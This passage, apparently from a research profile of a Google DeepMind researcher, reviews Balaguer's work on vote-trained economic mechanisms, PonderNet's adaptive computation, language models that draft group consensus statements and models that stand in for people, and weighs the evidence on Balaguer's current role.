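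*Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) extends research on this problem to networks in which every member is also a local pool of resources.

### Objections and replies

A rule trained to win majority votes might do so at the expense of a minority. Koster and colleagues acknowledge this risk of a "tyranny of the majority". They think it is less serious in their game, where the poorer players are the majority, as in real income distributions. For other uses, they suggest adding protections for minorities to the system's goal, much as laws protect minorities in a democracy.

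In Experiment 3, the rule that neglected the richest player was less popular overall, which is somewhat reassuring. But everyone else depended on that player's contributions, which gave the player leverage. A minority with nothing to withhold would not have this protection, and none of the experiments tested such a case.

Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025), including Balaguer, return to the problem in *Deep mechanism design*, a perspective article in *PNAS*. They are mostly Google DeepMind employees assessing methods they helped create. They suggest choosing participants more carefully and using better voting rules. They also accept that counting votes is a limited version of democracy, since it leaves out deliberation, institutions and leadership, and they hope language models may help people deliberate.

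A small online game also differs greatly from a real economy. The investment game took 20 to 30 minutes and paid at most £8. Players hadn't earned their endowments and didn't know whether a person or a machine was dividing the fund. Koster and colleagues say that people might have preferred a human referee if they had known. They present Democratic AI as a research method, with elected people still deciding which policies to adopt, and reject any reading of it as support for "AI government". Tacchetti and colleagues describe the field as largely at the proof-of-concept stage and say that these rules are not ready for real use.

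They also describe difficulties that would grow outside the laboratory. People who know that their behaviour will train a rule may act strategically to influence it, and current methods offer no guarantee against this. Simulated players can also fail when a whole group changes its behaviour at once, for example when so many people own telephones that everyone else wants one. While HCMD-zero learns, people must live under unfinished rules. Balaguer and colleagues say this is acceptable only where it is safe, and suggest starting from a rule already trained in simulation or ruling out harmful options in advance.

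People may also find it hard to contest a rule that they can't understand. Koster and colleagues deliberately gave the Democratic AI system no memory, so its rule depends only on the current round and they could draw it as a two-dimensional chart. Players rated this rule more transparent and predictable than both the rule from Experiment 3 and equal shares. But hardly any rule is simpler than equal shares, so the ratings may reflect what people liked more than what they understood.

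According to the preprint, people keep some control because they choose the rival rules. HCMD-zero trains without rivals, so it lacks that safeguard. Tacchetti and colleagues describe the conflict between a system's power and its transparency as unsolved and possibly unavoidable.

The common-pool study has a more promising answer. Its planner did have memory, which made it hard to explain, so Koster and colleagues wrote a simple rule that imitates it. The rule mixes equal shares with shares in proportion to what each person last returned. The weight on equal shares is

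w = (R/200)²²

where R is the current size of the pool and 200 is its maximum. With a full pool, everyone gets the same. At 90% full, w is only about 0.1, so people who returned little get little. In a direct comparison, a retrained AI planner produced somewhat higher total earnings, but the simple rule left people more equal. Players also found the simple rule fairer and easier to understand, and said they would rather play under it again. McKee and colleagues similarly replaced their planner with a simple rule, and it raised cooperation about as much. In both studies, people could have used the AI to discover a rule and then adopted a version that they could read and argue about.

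## What else has Balaguer done at DeepMind, with whom, and what is the present role?

Besides work on economic rules, Balaguer has worked at DeepMind on neural networks that adjust how long they compute, and on language models that might help groups of people agree. A paper from February 2025 is the latest reasonably good evidence that Balaguer works at Google DeepMind. No dated first-hand source gives a current job title.

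### A network that learns when to stop

Most neural networks do as much computation for an easy input as for a hard one of the same size. In *PonderNet*, Andrea Banino, Balaguer and Blundell (2021) trained networks to match the amount of computation to the difficulty of the problem. Banino and Balaguer contributed equally to the paper.

PonderNet runs the same network repeatedly. Each step n produces an answer, an internal state to pass on to the next step, and a number λ_n, which is the probability of halting at this step if the network has not halted already. The overall probability of halting at step n is

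p_n = λ_n × ∏(1 − λ_j)

where the product runs over the earlier steps, j = 1 to n − 1, and gives the chance of getting past all of them. Suppose the first three values of λ are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.75. Then:

- p₁ = 0.2
- p₂ = 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4
- p₃ = 0.75 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.3

That leaves a 10% chance of a fourth step. If the limit is three steps, the network halts there anyway, so p₃ becomes 0.4 and the average length is 2.2 steps.

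A trained network halts at random with these probabilities and gives its answer from that step. During training, it computes many steps and tries to minimise

L = Σ p_n × ℓ_n + β × KL(p ‖ prior)

Here ℓ_n is the error of the answer at step n. If the errors in the example are 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1, the first term is 0.18 + 0.12 + 0.04 = 0.34. The network can reduce this term by improving its answers or by halting more often at the steps where they are good. The second term, weighted by β, measures how far the halting probabilities are from a pattern the researchers choose in advance, in which the chance of halting is λ_p at every step. This pulls the average number of steps towards 1/λ_p and encourages the network to try different lengths.

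An earlier method, Alex Graves's Adaptive Computation Time (2016), averaged the answers from all the steps. Its success depended heavily on a setting that balanced accuracy against computation. PonderNet averages the errors instead and was much less sensitive to its own setting, λ_p. It failed only when λ_p was 0.9, which allows for little more than one step. When λ_p corresponded to ten steps, the network used about three.

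In one test, the network had to determine whether a list of 1s, −1s and 0s contained an odd number of 1s. After training on lists with up to 48 non-zero entries, PonderNet was almost perfect on lists with 49 to 96, while the older method did no better than chance. PonderNet took about five steps on these longer problems, almost twice as many as on lists like those it had trained on.

PonderNet solved all 20 question-answering tasks in the bAbI set. The Universal Transformer, which has the same architecture but uses Graves's method, had also solved them all. Banino and colleagues report 1,658 steps for PonderNet and 10,161 for the Universal Transformer. PonderNet's average error was also lower, at 0.15 against 0.29, but that difference means little given spreads of 0.9 and 1.4.

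A third task required the network to link A with C after seeing only A with B and B with C. PonderNet scored 97.9%, the Universal Transformer 85.6%, and a system designed for the task 98.3%. When several PonderNet modules feed into one another, the computation needed to train them grows exponentially with their number.

PonderNet is an earlier method of adaptive computation. Large language models now mostly vary how much they compute by writing out more or less reasoning. *Learning to Ponder* (2025) describes a small controller that sets how long a model refines its internal state.

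### Statements that a group can accept

In Democratic AI, people voted on rules for sharing money. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) took a related approach to political opinions in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*. They fine-tuned Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters, to write statements that people with differing views would accept.

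Groups of four or five people in the UK each wrote a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the speed limit. The language model wrote 16 candidate statements from these opinions. A second model predicted how strongly each person would agree with each candidate, given that person's own opinion, and a formula combined the predictions into a group score for each candidate. The participants then rated the winning statement and others for agreement and quality on seven-point scales.

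In two rounds of training, the researchers fine-tuned the writing model on statements rated high in quality and used the agreement ratings to train the model that predicts what people will like.

The formula for the group's score comes from welfare economics:

W = [(u₁^(1−α) + … + u_n^(1−α)) / n]^(1/(1−α))

u_i is person i's predicted agreement and α is the aversion to inequality. With α = 0, W is the average. As α grows, W approaches the score of the least satisfied person. In an invented example, four people's predicted agreement is 6, 6, 6 and 2 for statement A, and 5, 5, 4 and 4 for statement B. A has the higher average, 5 against 4.5, but its least satisfied person scores only 2, compared with 4 for B.

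In a separate experiment, different versions of the formula made no reliable difference to either the average rating or the lowest one. Bakker and colleagues therefore can't conclude that the choice of version changes what the system does, although the formula looks like a way to protect minorities, which was a weak point of the rules trained on votes. They report their main results for the plain average.

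Groups preferred the trained model's statements to those of Chinchilla given only a prompt more than 70% of the time. Participants gave the trained model's statements a higher average rating than the other members' opinions 78% of the time, and they rated their favourite statement above their favourite opinion 65% of the time. On topics that were new to the model, these two figures were 76% and 59.5%.

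The comparison with people favors the model, because participants were writing to express their own views, not to find common ground. The results on questions that divided a group, about half of the total, are a better sign of usefulness. On 40.8% of those questions, everyone in the group agreed at least somewhat with at least one of the model's statements.

The model draws on what the group wrote and doesn't just produce pleasant statements that anyone would accept. When the researchers left some people's opinions out without telling them, those people agreed with the statements less, by 0.47 points, than people whose opinions the model had used. Both groups rated the statements' quality about the same. The researchers don't know exactly why people like the statements, and good writing may be part of the reason. They also warn that someone could present such a statement as unanimous when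 a minority disagrees.

According to the contribution statement, Balaguer worked with Martin Chadwick, Hannah Sheahan and Michiel Bakker to design and build the app and infrastructure for collecting the human data. The statement does not list Balaguer among those who conceived the project, trained the models, analysed the data or wrote the paper.

### Language models as stand-ins for people

In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) trained language models to stand in for people in group discussions, much as simulated players had done in the investment game. Balaguer is the sixth of nine authors.

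They first had to define a good stand-in. Copying a person's exact words is more than anyone needs, because two differently worded comments can have the same effect on a decision. But small errors can also add up over several rounds of discussion. Jarrett and colleagues therefore judge a stand-in by the outcome:

Representativity = max 𝓛(E[Q(ω)], E[Q(ω′)])

ω is the group's decision when the real people take part, and ω′ is the decision when stand-ins replace some or all of them. Q gives each person's payoff from a decision, E is the average over possible outcomes, and 𝓛 measures the difference. The maximum is over all the decision procedures and payoffs under consideration. Despite the name, a lower value means a better stand-in.

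The experiment used 1,662 discussions with 2,290 people in the UK. In each one, three to five people wrote opinions on a question, a language model drafted a consensus statement, the people criticised the draft, and the model revised it. The model came from a 2024 article in *Science* that continued Bakker and colleagues' project, though Balaguer did not co-author that article. According to Jarrett and colleagues, people preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators.

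The researchers used stand-ins for participants only to criticise the drafts. They fine-tuned versions of Chinchilla with 1 billion and 30 billion parameters to write the criticism a participant would have written, given the question, that person's opinion and the draft. They trained the models on data from 1,828 people and tested them on data from 462 others.

In one example, a participant supported some form of wealth tax but feared that a severe one would drive rich people abroad. The larger fine-tuned model's output expressed agreement with the draft and the same worry. The smaller fine-tuned model's output contained only agreement and praise for the draft's nuance. Without fine-tuning, the larger model's output expressed doubt that the tax was needed at all.

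When fine-tuned stand-ins replaced one participant or the whole group, the predicted payoffs from the revised statement fell little or not at all. Stand-ins without fine-tuning lowered the payoffs significantly. Replacing the whole group is the more informative test, because the mediator tended to ignore unusual criticisms, so a single bad stand-in could do little to lower the payoffs.

This shows that the method is feasible, but not that people would feel represented, because another model estimated the payoffs and no participant judged the stand-ins. The experiment also used only one mediator and one way of estimating payoffs, whereas the definition covers the worst case over many. If the draft already satisfied the group, a bland critic could do well on this measure without representing anyone's concerns.

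Jarrett and colleagues acknowledge that human endorsement is the strongest test. They intend the stand-ins for simulations in which researchers can improve a decision procedure before trying it on people, and they don't recommend replacing people in real decisions.

### The main collaborators

Christopher Summerfield is a link between Balaguer's work at Oxford and at DeepMind. Summerfield led the Oxford group in which Balaguer wrote the thesis, and they worked together on the subway study, the rule-discovery experiment and the papers comparing people with algorithms. Neurotree also lists papers from those years on how people combine visual evidence and how the brain tracks rewards.

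Balaguer and Summerfield continued to collaborate at DeepMind. Summerfield co-authored Democratic AI, both of its 2022 successors, the common-pool study and the two language-model papers. The 2022 paper with Bakker lists Summerfield at both DeepMind and Oxford.

Raphael Koster worked with Balaguer mainly on rules for groups, though their earliest joint paper in dblp, from 2019, is about how people simplify physical scenes to imagine them efficiently. Matthew Botvinick co-authored that paper too, then worked with them on Democratic AI, HCMD-zero and the common-pool study. The final dataset of the common-pool study had 4,952 participants, whom Koster and colleagues sorted into groups of four through an online lobby.

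Andrea Tacchetti also worked on Democratic AI and the common-pool study, and is the last author of HCMD-zero, *The Good Shepherd* and the paper on stand-ins. The last author in this field is often the senior one, but the three author lists don't show whether Tacchetti was. Tacchetti led the *PNAS* perspective on mechanism design.

Bakker's work with Balaguer is mostly about agreement expressed in words. They worked together on the 2022 paper, which Bakker led, as well as the paper on stand-ins and the study of cooperation in networks.

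PonderNet stands apart from all this, since none of these five people is an author.

### The latest documented role

Two publications from 2025 place Balaguer at Google DeepMind. The February paper on stand-ins lists the company as Balaguer's affiliation. The *PNAS* perspective, published in June, declares Balaguer an employee, but the journal accepted it in July 2024, so the declaration may predate publication by almost a year.

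February 2025 is therefore the latest date with reasonably good evidence of employment, and even that is not certain, because researchers who have left an institution sometimes still list it on papers about work they did there. The experiments in the February paper used Chinchilla and PaLM 2, which date from 2022 and 2023, so much of the work may have been finished well before the paper came out.

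An undated, machine-written summary of an online profile gives Balaguer's job title as "Research Engineer", but no first-hand page confirms it. A search for preprints posted since June 2025 found none by Balaguer, but it was not exhaustive, and people in industry can work for years without publishing. Balaguer may still be at Google DeepMind, but the current title and team are unknown.

Balaguer is also listed among the "Core Contributors" to *Gemini* (2023), Google's report on its first Gemini models. The report uses this term for people who had a significant impact throughout the project, but the list is long and randomly ordered, and it does not describe what each person did.

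Apart from a doctoral thesis on human decision-making, no talks, interviews or essays by Balaguer alone have come to light. Balaguer's known views on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people want, come from papers with several authors. Bakker and colleagues, for example, object to training models for a single typical user, because people's values differ. Balaguer is an author of that paper but, according to its contribution statement, did not help write it. HCMD-zero and *The Good Shepherd*, with Balaguer as first author, are probably better guides to Balaguer's own thinking, although they also have several authors.
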